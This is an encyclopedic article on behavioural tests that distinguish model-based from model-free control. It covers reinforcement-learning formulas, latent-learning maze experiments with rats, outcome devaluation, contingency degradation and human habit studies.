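# Behavioral tests that distinguish model-based from model-free control

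## Two ways to choose an action, and the logic of testing for them

Behavioral tests of model-based and model-free control are experiments that use choices alone to tell how a person or an animal decides what to do. In model-based control, the chooser works out where each action would lead, using learned knowledge of what leads to what and what each result is worth. In model-free control, the chooser relies on how rewarding each action has been in the past, without predicting what will follow. Both terms come from reinforcement learning, the mathematical study of how an agent (anything that acts) can learn from reward and punishment. The "model" is the agent's internal representation of its surroundings. The two kinds of control often lead to the same choice, so researchers look for situations in which they would lead to different ones. A pattern of choices expected under one kind of control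 but not the other is called a behavioral signature.

*Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) gives an everyday example. A student goes to the main cafeteria for lunch and finds a stand with samples from a new cafe elsewhere on campus, which are far better than the cafeteria's own food. The next day, a student who plans with a mental map of the campus walks to the new cafe, while one who relies on past reward returns to the cafeteria, even more readily than before because the last visit went so well.

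The question also arises for AI systems, because people often infer from behavior alone that a system plans. That inference is risky because very different internal processes may generate similar behavior, as *The LoCA Regret* (van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues, 2020) points out.

### The two calculations

Reinforcement learning describes any such choice with four terms. A state is a situation the agent can be in, and an action is something it can do there. A transition is the move from one state to the next that an action causes. The move may happen only with some probability. A reward is a number that measures how good the immediate result is. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* illustrates the last two terms with a driver. Knowing that a left turn at this intersection leads to Cedar Street is knowledge of a transition, and knowing how desirable it is to be on Cedar Street is knowledge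 of a reward. Rewards depend on the agent's needs as well as on the world. For example, Dolan and Dayan (2013) note in *Goals and Habits in the Brain* that water is worth more to a thirsty animal.

Most formulations also discount rewards, so a later reward counts for less than an immediate one. The discount factor, γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, food worth 10 counts as 9 if it is one step away and 8.1 if it is two. The value of an action a in a state s, written Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect after taking it. An agent that knew these values would only have to pick the action with the highest one. Model-based and model-free control estimate these values differently.

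A model-free agent keeps a stored value for each action in each state and corrects it after every experience. The standard rule, Q-learning, is

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Here s is the state the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received, and s′ is the state it reached. The symbol a′ stands for any action available in s′, and "max" selects the highest stored value among those actions. The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best action in s′, minus the old stored value, which served as the prediction. The learning rate α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how far the stored value moves toward the new estimate, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old value.

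Under this rule, each experience changes only one entry, the value of the action just taken in the state just left. That entry is a single number and doesn't record which food or room it came from.

A model-based agent computes the value when it needs it:

Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′)

R(s,a) is the immediate reward that the agent expects from action a in state s. P(s′|s,a) is the probability, according to the agent's model, that this action leads to state s′. V(s′) is the value of that next state, which is the value of the best action available there. Σ sums these values over all possible next states, each weighted by its probability. To find V(s′), the agent repeats the calculation from s′, and so on to the end of each path, which produces a tree of possible futures. *Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) presents the same two methods in slightly different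 notation, with η for the learning rate and rewards attached to the state that the agent reaches.

Planning of this kind takes a lot of computation. According to the survey by Carvalho and colleagues, each pass of one standard method for finding the best action in every state takes a number of steps that grows with the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Simulating whole trajectories takes even more computation, because the number of simulations required grows exponentially with their length. A model-free agent avoids this work because it only looks up a number before acting.

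In a world that does not change, the extra work of planning gives no visible advantage by the end of training. Given enough experience and suitable learning rates, Q-learning settles on the true values of the best actions, which are the same values a planner computes from an accurate model. A rat that runs a familiar maze perfectly could therefore be using either method, and an experimenter has to change something to find out which.

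### A choice between two rooms

Suppose an agent stands at a starting point with two doors. The left door leads to a room with food worth 10, and the right door leads to a room with food worth 5. Walking through a door brings no reward in itself, each trial ends when the agent has eaten, and γ is 0.9.

A model-free agent with a learning rate of 0.5 starts with all its stored values at zero. On its first trip to the left it finds the food, and the value of eating in the left room rises to 5. The value of choosing left stays at 0, because the stored value of the left room was still zero when the agent walked through the door. On the second trip the value of choosing left rises to 2.25, and on the third to 4.5. Credit for the food moves back toward the starting point one step at a time. After many trips through both doors, the stored values settle at 9 for left and 4.5 for right.

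A model-based agent needs only one trip through each door to learn where the doors lead and what the food is worth. It then calculates 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for left and 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for right, so it goes left, as the model-free agent does. If the left door opened onto the right-hand room one time in five, the agent would use the weighted sum of the two rooms' values, and left would be worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5) = 8.1.

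Now the experimenter puts the agent directly in the left room, where the food has gone bad and is worth 1. The agent eats there until it has fully learned the food's new worth. Then the experimenter returns it to the starting point and lets it choose.

| | Value of left | Value of right | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either agent, after training | 9 | 4.5 | left |
| Model-free agent, after the visit to the left room | 9 | 4.5 | left |
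| Model-based agent, after the visit to the left room | 0.9 | 4.5 | right |

The model-free agent has learned that eating in the left room gives a reward of 1. But it did not go through the left door to get there, so its stored value for choosing left has not changed. The model-based agent uses the new reward to calculate the value of choosing left, 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and goes right.

If the model-free agent keeps choosing, it eventually comes to agree with the planner. Its first trip to the left produces a prediction error of 0.9 − 9 = −8.1, which lowers the stored value to 4.95. That is still above 4.5, so the agent goes left again. The value then falls to about 2.9, and the agent goes right on its third choice. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would need eight trips to the left before it switched. An experimenter who looked only at the choices after the switch would see no difference between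 the two agents.

### What the tests have in common

Psychologists' tests use very different apparatus, but they share the logic of the two rooms. The experimenter changes one fact about the world, keeps the subject from experiencing how that change affects a particular choice, and then observes that choice.

Tests change a single fact because model-based and model-free agents store it in different places. Carvalho and colleagues explain that when a route is blocked or the value of one state changes, a model-based agent usually has to correct its model at only one point. But a model-free agent has to relearn the stored value of every action that leads toward that state, because the old fact went into each of those values.

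The hard part is keeping the subject from learning through experience that its old choice now leads to bad food. According to *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind*, a model-free system cannot adjust its choices to a changed environment unless it directly experiences their long-term consequences. The experimenter therefore carries the agent into the room with the bad food, because walking there through the left door even once would give it some of that experience. For the same reason, experimenters often test animals in extinction, meaning that the action no longer produces any food. A rat that received the spoiled food each time it pressed a lever could learn from that to stop, so its slowing down would not be evidence of planning. Since animals also slow down when food stops coming, experimenters need to compare them with animals for whom the food has kept its value.

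An experimenter can change facts other than the reward. Drummond and Niv (2024) describe two sorts of change that an animal should respond to if it knows what its action brings. It should press a lever less once it has eaten its fill of the food, which changes the value of the outcome, and it should stop if pressing no longer brings the food, which changes the transition. An experimenter can also add a new fact, for instance by putting food for the first time into a maze that a rat has already explored.

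Such a test gives stronger evidence when the subject passes than when it fails. If the subject's first choice reflects the change, the simple model-free rule cannot have produced it, although some related rules could. One is a successor representation, which stores predictions of future states instead of bare values and passes some of these tests. If the choice does not reflect the change, the subject may still have a model. For example, a person who forgets that the food has gone bad will still walk through the left door. Collins and Cockburn point out that a planner has to identify its goal, search its model for a path and act on the plan, and that a failure at any of these steps can make it look model-free.

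### From the maze to the algorithms

The dispute behind these tests is much older than the formulas. Stimulus-response theory dominated the psychology of learning for the first half of the twentieth century. It drew partly on the law of effect, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike's principle that an action followed by reward becomes more likely in future. On this view, rewarded practice strengthens a connection between a situation and a response, but the reward does not become part of what the animal knows. Edward Tolman, a psychologist at Berkeley, thought this account was too simple even for rats. He held that a rat in a maze builds up something like a map of its surroundings and uses it to find its way. According to Dolan and Dayan, both camps agreed that rats make fewer errors and take less time as they gain experience. Ordinary learning curves therefore could not settle the dispute,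 and researchers turned to experiments in which rats explored a maze without any reward.

Mazes are not ideal for this purpose because an animal may find its way by a special faculty for geometry, or may simply be drawn toward places it associates with food, whatever its actions bring about. Later experimenters therefore switched to levers and chains, and replaced the idea of a map with a stricter definition. An action is goal-directed if it depends on knowledge of what the action produces and if the animal wants that outcome at the moment of choice. A habit is an action that past reward has strengthened and that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value.

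In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan connected these categories to reinforcement learning. They identified habits with model-free control, which they called caching, and goal-directed actions with model-based control, which they called tree search. They based this match on how each responds to a change in reward. When an outcome loses its value, tree search and goal-directed actions adjust immediately, while cached values and habits do not.

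They also offered a reason why a brain might have both systems. Each system's estimates are uncertain for different reasons, and the brain should act on whichever estimate is more certain. Tree search makes better use of scarce data, because every new experience immediately affects the values of all the actions that lead up to it. But it adds error with each step, because a real brain can only approximate the search. Caching uses data less efficiently but avoids this source of error. In simulations of a rat that presses a lever and then goes to a food tray, tree search was more certain early in training. With long training, caching became more certain for the lever press, which is two steps from the food, but not for the visit to the tray, which is one step away. The theory thus explained why some practiced actions might become habits and others might not. However, Daw and colleagues built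 the model to explain results that were already published, and they aimed to reproduce the general pattern without fitting the numbers.

The mapping remains a hypothesis. It was introduced with the words "we propose" and "we suggest", and van Seijen and colleagues still call the mapping a hypothesis, though they describe separate habitual and deliberative systems as well established. For years, researchers used tests of changed outcomes and tests built on sequences of choices as if they measured the same thing. In 2014, Friedel, Koch and colleagues wrote in *Devaluation and sequential decisions* that nobody had still directly checked whether they did.

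*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* reports two experiments with human participants. Participants learned a multistage task, and their trial-to-trial choices showed how much they used a model. The experimenters later made some of the outcomes worthless. Participants whose learning had been more model-based adjusted their behavior more to the loss, which supports the link between model-based control and goal-directed action. The experiments gave no evidence that the model-free signature was separately related to this adjustment, so the link between model-free control and habit has weaker support.

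There is also a reason in principle to doubt that second link. Under Thorndike's law of exercise, which he proposed alongside his law of effect, an animal tends to repeat an action simply because it has performed that action often. Such a habit needs no stored value, whereas a model-free agent chooses by stored values and will give up an action after enough bad outcomes.

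## Latent learning in the maze

Latent learning is learning that has no use when it happens and shows in behavior only once it becomes useful. The psychologist H. C. Blodgett introduced the term in 1929, after an experiment at Berkeley with hungry rats in a maze of six units. At each unit a rat could take the correct turn or enter a blind alley, and each wrong entry counted as an error. Each rat ran the maze once a day.

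One group of rats found food at the end of the maze from the first day. A second group found nothing there for six days and ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. From the seventh day on, they found food in the maze. A third group first found food on the third day. Croake (1973), in *Aprendizaje sin reforzamiento* ("Learning without reinforcement"), a review of this research, reports that the second group entered as many blind alleys on the seventh day as on the first. Once these rats had found food, their errors fell almost immediately to the first group's level.

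Tolman and C. H. Honzik obtained a similar result in 1930 with larger groups and a maze of 14 T-shaped units. One group always found food, one never did, and one found it from day 11 onward. On day 12 the third group performed as well as the first, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data. Ormrod (2008) adds that the third group later did better than the first. Errors also fell slightly over the 17 days among the rats that never found food.

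### Why the drop has to be sudden

The evidence for earlier learning comes from comparing the switched rats, which first found food on day 11, with the rats that always found food. By day 12, the switched rats had found food once, as the always-fed rats had by day 2. If food were necessary for learning, the switched rats should have performed about as well on day 12 as the always-fed rats did on day 2. Instead, they matched the always-fed rats on day 12, which had already found food 11 times. A gradual fall in errors after day 11 would not be evidence of earlier learning, because rats that start learning on the day the food arrives also improve gradually.

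This is a problem for a theory of learning by reward alone. Suppose the model-free learner from the previous section starts with all its stored values at zero. During the first ten days, every move brings a reward of 0 and leads to a place whose stored value is 0, so the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the values don't change. After ten runs, the learner still turns at random, just like one that has never seen the maze.

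On day 11 the learner finds food, which raises the value of the correct turn at the last choice point. The values at the other 13 choice points stay at zero, so on day 12 the learner enters blind alleys there as often as before. As in the two-room example, each run carries credit back by only one step. By day 17, after seven rewarded runs, the food has affected only the last seven choices. The first choice would not change until the fourteenth rewarded run, a week after the experiment ended.

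Some model-free learners learn faster because they keep a fading record of their recent choices and update all of them when food arrives. But such a learner would also start from zero on day 11, so on day 12 it should do no better than the always-fed rats did on day 2. A model-based learner that already knows where each turn leads could change its behavior after a single run, because it only has to learn that there is food at the end.

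### How often the effect appeared

Blodgett's experiment led to many others. In 1951 Donald Thistlethwaite reviewed the field and sorted the experiments into four designs, which Croake later used to list positive and negative reports.

| Design | Positive reports | Negative reports |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded runs through the maze, then food | 6 | 2 |
| Free exploration of an empty maze, then food | 9 | 2 |
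| Sated rats run past food or water, then tested hungry or thirsty | 6 | 2 |
| Hungry or thirsty rats run past a reward they do not need, then tested when they need it | 6 | 11 |

These counts of papers don't reflect the size of the effects. They are also somewhat generous, because one of the nine positive reports of free exploration, by Karn and Porter, found a difference in the expected direction that was not statistically significant.

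Two studies failed to reproduce Blodgett's own result, one by Reynolds and one by Paul Meehl and Kenneth MacCorquodale. Croake suggests they failed because they used dry food instead of Blodgett's wet mash, and because Reynolds's rats already had experience of other mazes. Croake proposed these explanations after the results were known, and differences in the food could just as well explain why other experiments succeeded.

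### Hidden rewards and stronger motivation

Stimulus-response theorists had two main replies. The first was that the unfed rats received a reward other than food. Reaching the end of the maze got them out of it, and backing out of a blind alley released them from a confined space. MacCorquodale and Meehl found some support for this when they let hungry rats explore a copy of Blodgett's maze with no food or water in it. The rats came to avoid the blind alleys, and the experimenters concluded that escape from a blind alley was itself rewarding.

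Getting out of the maze may have taught the rats something, but that alone cannot explain why errors dropped suddenly on day 12 in the group that first found food on day 11. Tolman and Honzik's control rats, which never found food, also got out of the maze every day, yet a graph in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that they improved only a little.

The second reply was that food makes a rat more motivated to use a habit it already has. Clark Hull, a leading stimulus-response theorist, treated habit strength, drive and incentive as separate quantities, as *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* explains. According to Croake, the latent-learning results led Hull to add the incentive term to his theory. In *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, Philip Jensen (1957) considers Meehl and MacCorquodale's version the most satisfactory of the stimulus-response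 accounts. In this account, the unrewarded runs leave a rat with a slightly stronger habit of taking the correct turn than of entering the blind alley. When the rat finds food, the maze begins to arouse a drive for food. This drive multiplies the strength of both habits, which widens the gap between them.

A small difference in strength between two responses can have a large effect on behavior when drive multiplies it. Suppose the correct turn has a strength of 0.3 and the blind alley 0.2, and the probability of turning correctly is 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the difference in strength multiplied by drive. With a drive of 1, d is 0.1 and the rat turns correctly 52% of the time. With a drive of 30, d is 3 and it turns correctly 95% of the time. In a maze of 14 units, the expected number of wrong turns falls from 6.7 to 0.7, although the rat has learned nothing new about the route. A model-free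 agent could improve in the same way if mild rewards had left its stored values slightly unequal and stronger motivation made it choose the higher-valued action more consistently.

Comparison with the group that never found food cannot rule out this motivational explanation, because food never raised that group's motivation. The explanation requires rats to have some preference for the correct turn before the food appears. Tolman and Honzik's unfed rats improved a little, so they may have had one. Blodgett's unfed rats showed no such improvement, so his result is harder to explain this way, although variation between rats could have hidden a weak preference.

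Another stimulus-response theorist, Edwin Guthrie, held that reward matters only because it removes the animal from the situation in which it has just responded. Philip Jensen points out that in Blodgett's maze, doors closed behind the rats and removed them from that situation whether or not there was food. On Guthrie's theory, the fed and unfed groups should therefore have performed alike, but they did not.

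### Free exploration before the food

Experiments with the second design make both replies harder to defend. Haney let rats roam an empty maze for 72 hours over four nights, while a control group spent the same nights in a rectangular alley without dead ends. When both groups ran the maze for food, the explorers at first made half as many errors as the controls. Philip Jensen prefers this design to Blodgett's because the control rats get as much handling and time in an enclosure as the explorers. By the time Blodgett compared his groups, they differed in several ways.

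Leaving a maze may itself be rewarding, so Buxton put rats in and took them out at varying points so that the end of the maze had no special connection with escape. After three nights of exploration, he placed each hungry rat directly in the goal box, let it eat a few bites, and moved it to the start. The rats that had explored were better at finding their way back to the food than those that had not.

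John Seward's 1949 experiments removed the initial preference that the motivational explanation depends on. His rats explored a T-maze with a different box at the end of each arm and no food in either. He then fed each rat in one of the boxes and returned it to the start. Most of the rats that had explored chose the correct arm, while rats that had not explored did no better than chance. Multiplying two equal habits by a stronger drive leaves them equal, so increased motivation cannot explain the choice. The rats had to connect an arm with the box at its end. They no longer chose correctly when Seward removed the cues either inside or outside the maze, which suggests that their learning depended on recognizing the place. Seward leaned toward stimulus-response theory and explained such results by an internal "surrogate response" that stands in for the real one.

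Tolman and Gleitman ran an experiment even closer to the two-room test described earlier. Their rats ate equally often in both end boxes of a T-maze. The experimenters then carried the boxes to another room, where each rat received food in one and an electric shock in the other. Two hours later they put the boxes back and let the rats choose, and 22 of 25 turned away from the side with the shock box. The rats had never been shocked after turning that way. A simple model-free learner would still have valued both turns equally, unless it could recognize the box from the choice point and avoid it on sight.

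Philip Jensen's experiments show that free exploration does not always give a rat a usable map. He was testing his adviser M. R. Denny's theory that rats tire of the stimuli in blind alleys and begin to avoid them, rather than learning the layout. In the first experiment, rats explored a maze with blind alleys for six hours, and later reached food more efficiently than rats that had not explored it. In the second, rats explored only the correct path, with the blind alleys closed off, and had no advantage when the alleys were opened. The third used an open maze with many routes and no dead ends, and again the explorers did no better than the controls.

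An animal that forms a general map should have benefited in the third experiment, because knowing the layout would help it return to food it had already found. The result therefore counts against the broad claim that exploring rats learn maps. Seward's T-maze, however, had no blind alleys of the ordinary kind, so avoiding dead ends does not explain why his rats chose the arm that led to food.

### Hungry, thirsty and sated rats

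The third design tests whether rats learn where a reward is when they have no use for it. Kenneth Spence and Ronald Lippitt ran it at the University of Iowa in a Y-shaped maze with food at the end of one arm and water at the end of the other. The rats ate and drank their fill before each run. To give them a mild reason to keep running, the experimenters put them in a cage with other rats after each run, whichever arm they had taken. The experimenters later made some rats hungry and others thirsty.

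On the first test, the hungry rats went to the food side more often than chance, and the thirsty rats to the water side. Spence and Lippitt had withheld water from the rats that favored the food side and food from those that favored the water side, so a rat that only repeated its preferred turn would have failed. A model-free learner has no good way to pass, because neither food nor water was rewarding during training.

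The next day the experimenters reversed the rats' needs, and this time the rats did not switch sides. In 1948, Meehl and MacCorquodale found that rats did switch in a maze whose two arms were easier to tell apart. Kendler's rats failed the test altogether, though he tested only 12 of them. Maltzman's rats also failed, in a maze that had a cage with a companion beyond each food or water box. Croake suspects that they were too interested in their companions to notice the food or water they passed.

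Results were worse when the rats were hungry or thirsty during training (last row of the table). In most of these experiments, thirsty rats were trained to find water in a maze that also contained food, then tested when hungry. Christie found that rats trained while hungry could later find water when thirsty, but rats trained while thirsty kept going to the water when hungry. In a further experiment, rats given some preliminary exploration managed both the switch from hunger to thirst and the reverse.

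An experiment by Walker suggests that an old preference can hide what a rat knows. His thirsty rats learned to choose the water side 95% of the time. He then removed the water and kept running the rats until they chose each side equally often. When he made them hungry, they went to the food side more often than chance, even though they had never needed the food there.

### Shortcuts

Tolman also wanted to know whether rats learn more of a place's layout than the routes they have run. In 1929 Karl Lashley had described a couple of rats that pushed up the cover of a maze near the start, ran across the top, and climbed down at the food. In 1946 Tolman, Benbow Ritchie and Donald Kalish ran a more systematic test. Rats learned to cross a round table, enter an alley, and follow a roundabout path to food. After 12 trials the experimenters blocked the alley and added a fan of new paths leading from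 the table.

Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013) explains that rats that knew only which responses had led to food should have taken path 9 or 10, close to the old one. The rats most often chose path 6, which ended about four inches in front of where the entrance to the food box had been. However, a lamp had shone down the last stretch of the original route, so a rat could have headed toward that familiar light without a map.

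Ritchie followed this up by training 50 rats to find food on one side or the other of a T-maze, then turning the starting path around so that they set out from the opposite side of the room. Forty-two of them chose one of the new paths and ran to its end. They tended to head for the correct side of the room but not the exact spot where the food had been, so anything they had learned about its location was approximate. Researchers still disagreed about how to interpret such results in 1996, when Benhamou published *No evidence for cognitive mapping in rats*.

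### Learning without performance

In *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and argued that many of them misdescribe the latent learning experiments. He considers it an error to say that the experiments proved beyond doubt that learning needs no reward, that behavioral theories could not explain the results, or that a cognitive map is the only explanation. In *Edward Chace Tolman*, a memoir of his former collaborator, Ritchie (1964) credits the experiments more modestly with exposing confusions in the belief that learning requires reward.

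The distinction between learning and performance holds whichever side was right about reward. In Hull's amended theory, rats also acquire habits during unrewarded runs, but these habits become visible only when food increases the rats' motivation. The results of Seward and of Tolman and Gleitman go further, suggesting that rats can connect a turn with the place it leads to before that place has any special value. But this connection does not require planning. With a successor representation, for example, an animal could combine stored predictions of which places it will visit with each place's current value, without working through the route step by step.

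## Outcome devaluation and the test for habits

A rat may know where a turn in a maze leads and still take it out of habit. The standard test for telling goal-directed actions from habits is outcome devaluation. Experimenters make an outcome less attractive and see whether the animal does less to get it.

In the usual experiment, a hungry rat first learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive while the rat is away from the lever, either by making the rat ill after it has eaten some or by letting it eat its fill. Finally, the rat returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. A goal-directed rat should press less than a rat that still likes the food, while a rat that presses out of habit should press just as much.

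### What each step rules out

Because the rat never falls ill after pressing, the illness cannot weaken the habit directly, but it might still make the rat sluggish or wary of the whole chamber. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, controlled for this by using two foods. Their rats earned one food by pressing and received the other free, whatever they did. The two foods came on separate days in the first experiment and alternated within each session in the second. The experimenters then gave one group an aversion to the earned food and the other an aversion to the free food. In both experiments, the rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less in extinction. Both groups had learned to dislike a food they knew from the experiment, so a general effect of illness cannot explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two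 aversions were about equally strong.

*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* shows why the lever must not deliver food during the test. In extinction, when pressing produced no food, rats that had learned an aversion to the food pressed as often as rats that had not. When the lever delivered food again, saline-treated rats with the aversion pressed less than saline-treated rats without it. An experimenter who ran only the second test would have concluded that the saline-treated rats' pressing was goal-directed.

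Many newer experiments use satiety and two levers. In *Chronic alcohol drinking persistently suppresses thalamostriatal excitation of cholinergic neurons*, rats learned to press one lever for food pellets and another for sugar solution. They then had an hour with either 25 g of pellets or 100 mL of the solution, followed by a ten-minute test with both levers and no rewards. The next day they filled up on the other reward and repeated the test. A full stomach may make a rat press less overall, but it should not turn the rat away from just one lever. The experimenters measured preference by subtracting presses for the devalued reward from presses for the valued one, then dividing by total presses. A rat that presses 60 times for the valued reward and 20 times for the devalued one scores 0.5, and a rat that ignores the devaluation scores about 0.

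### Practice, reward schedules and choice

In 1982 Adams reported that practice can make rats insensitive to devaluation. Klossek, Yu and Dickinson (2011) describe the experiment in *Choice and goal-directed behavior in preschool children*. Adams compared rats that had made 100 rewarded presses with rats that had made 500. After devaluation, the rats with 100 presses pressed less than controls whose food had kept its value, but the rats with 500 pressed as much as their controls. This result became the classic evidence that actions turn into habits with repetition.

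Dickinson later proposed that the number of presses matters less than whether the rat can tell that pressing more brings more food. On a ratio schedule, food comes after a certain number of presses, so a rat that doubles its pressing doubles its food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after a certain time and the next press collects it. If that time averages 30 seconds, a rat gets about two pellets a minute whether it presses 30 times or 60. Interval schedules should therefore produce habits sooner, and experiments with rats have generally found that they do.

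Dickinson's theory also implies that habits eventually form on ratio schedules, because a well-practiced rat presses so steadily that it no longer sees what happens when it presses less. The evidence for this prediction is less favorable. Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules*, found that rats' sensitivity to devaluation lasted through extended training and even seemed to grow. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed for alcohol on a ratio schedule, and drinking alcohol before the test still reduced their pressing after at least 100 sessions. Some rats had become less sensitive since the test at 50 sessions, and others more sensitive. Insensitivity does not always require extended training, however, as *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental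 learning* describes lever pressing that is insensitive to devaluation from the start.

Rats that choose between two actions for different foods also tend to stay goal-directed after extensive training, as Colwill and Rescorla found. This may be because experience of two foods helps a rat remember what each is like. To test this, Kosaki and Dickinson gave all their rats two foods in similar amounts. Some rats earned both by pressing different levers, while others earned one and got the other free. After long training, only the rats with two levers were still sensitive to devaluation.

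Klossek and colleagues found a similar effect in 42 children aged three and four. The children touched butterfly pictures on a screen to watch clips from two cartoons. Half could choose between two butterflies on every trial, and half saw only one butterfly at a time. Both groups watched about ten clips from each cartoon. The experimenters then made one cartoon boring by showing its three clips five times over. In a final one-minute test without clips, the children who had been able to choose preferred the butterfly for the other cartoon, while the rest showed no preference. Since training had lasted only about six minutes, long practice cannot explain the second group's lack of preference.

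Brain damage can make rats more habitual or more goal-directed, depending on its location. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex, an area at the front of the brain, press habitually after only a little training. Rats with damage to the neighboring infralimbic cortex remain goal-directed even after extended training. Deeper in the brain, damage to the dorsomedial striatum disrupts learning about what an action produces, while rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum stay goal-directed despite overtraining. Long practice therefore seems to build up a separate habit, which depends on different parts of the brain, and does not by itself make a rat forget what its action produces.

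### The search for habits in people

In 2009 Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty reported the first evidence of the overtraining effect in humans. Their 31 participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or Fritos, with a different abstract picture signaling each snack. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Each then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer pleasant. In the extinction test, the people with one day of training pressed less for that snack, while those with three days kept pressing for it.

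de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce such an effect, twice with the snack task itself. The last column of the table gives the Bayes factor, which here measures how much better the results fit a model in which training makes no difference to devaluation. Values above 1 favor that model, and values close to 1 are weak evidence either way.

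| Task | People | Training compared | Bayes factor against an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing pedals to avoid shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | 1.77 |
| Pressing pedals to avoid loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | 0.71 |
| Pressing keys for coins, with a rapid test | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per signal | 4.04 |
| Snack task in New York | 64 | 1 or 3 days | 3.96 |
| Snack task in Amsterdam | 51 | 1 or 3 days | 3.71 |

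In the pedal tasks, the experimenters devalued one outcome by disconnecting an electrode or removing an earpiece. People mostly stopped responding to the signal for that side, with average reductions of 74% and 79%. There was a slight hint of a training effect in the noise experiment, but the people with the most training were no less sensitive to devaluation than those with the least. The snack tasks involved substantial training. In New York, the three-day group averaged 8,642 presses and the one-day group 1,897.

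The two replications differed from Tricomi's study. Tricomi's participants were in a noisy scanner, and stress may encourage habits. Participants in the replications were also reminded every day that they did not have to press for food they no longer wanted. But Gera and colleagues later used a scanner and again found no effect of training. Pool and colleagues also found no effect in a study at several sites.

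Pool, Gera and their colleagues concluded from these failures that the task may create habits so quickly that more practice adds little, since most of their participants had not adjusted their pressing even after one day of training. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected instead that many participants still wanted the food. People who feel full may want a snack for later, and participants did not have to eat their winnings immediately.

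To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with gold bars and diamonds worth real money. After training, they announced that one of the two would now cost participants money. Among the 107 people analyzed, they found no significant difference between one day of training and three. They also used a statistical method to sort participants into groups, and 71 fell into a group that clearly adjusted to the change. That group included 40 of the 52 people who trained for three days but only 31 of the 55 who trained for one. If the task had produced habits in a single day, longer training should not have left people more flexible.

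In their own data and in both earlier datasets, people whose liking for the devalued reward fell least relative to the other reward also tended to change their pressing least. The correlations were 0.20 to 0.32, so weak devaluation probably explains only part of the apparent habits. The threat of losing money may also have given people a strong reason to override habits they did have.

Newer tasks try to prevent people from doing this by limiting their time to think. In the forced-response task of Hardwick and colleagues, people responded habitually when they had to answer very quickly but were goal-directed when they had longer to prepare. Three days may also be too short to form a strong habit. de Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took an average of 66 days to form a new everyday habit. They also describe a field experiment in which people with a strong habit of eating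 popcorn at the cinema ate it there even when it was stale, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room.

### Contingency degradation

Sensitivity to devaluation shows that an animal links its action with a particular outcome, but not that it knows the action causes the outcome. Pressing a lever might only remind a rat of the food. In the companion test, contingency degradation, pressing no longer improves the rat's chance of getting the food, but the food remains as attractive as before.

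Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of getting a pellet in any second when it presses, and no chance when it doesn't. The experimenter then starts giving free pellets, also with a 5% chance, in every second without a press. Presses still produce food as often as before, so on the stimulus-response view, food still reinforces the habit. But the rat now gains nothing by pressing, so it should press less if it is sensitive to the effect of its action.

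The rat might also press less because it is busy eating. Experimenters can check this with two levers, one for pellets and one for sugar solution. If they give free pellets, the rat should cut back mainly on the pellet lever. A distracted rat would press both levers less. So would a simple model-free learner that values waiting more because food now arrives without a press. Its stored values do not record which food each lever brings, so its pressing would not fall mainly on the pellet lever.

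### Belief and desire

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that an animal that passes both tests can be said to act on a belief that pressing the lever produces food and a desire for the food. If the rat presses because of the belief and desire together, changing either should change its behavior. Contingency degradation changes what the rat has reason to believe, and devaluation changes what it wants.

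The claim is about particular actions rather than whole animals. On this view, after 100 rewarded presses a rat could press a lever because of what it believes and wants, and after 500 it could press the same lever out of habit.

The main objection is that the tests are too easy to pass. A person who believes that a shop sells bread can use that belief to go there when hungry, send a friend there, or avoid the street when the bakery is on fire. A rat's knowledge of a lever may only connect pressing with pellets. A computer program with one number for how often pressing works and another for how good the food is could pass both tests, but few people would say it has beliefs. A defender can reply that a belief is whatever plays this role in producing action, even if it has few uses. More lever experiments will not settle this, because the two sides disagree about what a belief is.

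### Why a failed test is hard to interpret

An animal that keeps pressing after devaluation may not have registered that it no longer wants the food, so its pressing is not necessarily a habit. Dickinson, Balleine and colleagues confirmed in *Motivational control after extended instrumental training* that making rats less hungry has no detectable effect on their pressing in extinction unless they have already eaten the pellets when less hungry. Apparently a rat has to learn from experience that the food is less enjoyable in that state.

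Experimenters can look for other signs that the devaluation worked. In the amphetamine study, the rats that kept pressing the lever for devalued food went to the food tray less often than their controls. They had therefore learned to dislike the food, even though they did not use this knowledge when pressing the lever.

A practiced animal may also run several movements together as one unit. A rat might decide to begin a burst of pressing and then complete it without reconsidering each press. The decision to begin could still be goal-directed. Such sequences form more easily when every trial is alike, as in most experiments with rats. Tricomi's task mixed the keys and snacks at random, which may be one reason habits are harder to produce with it.

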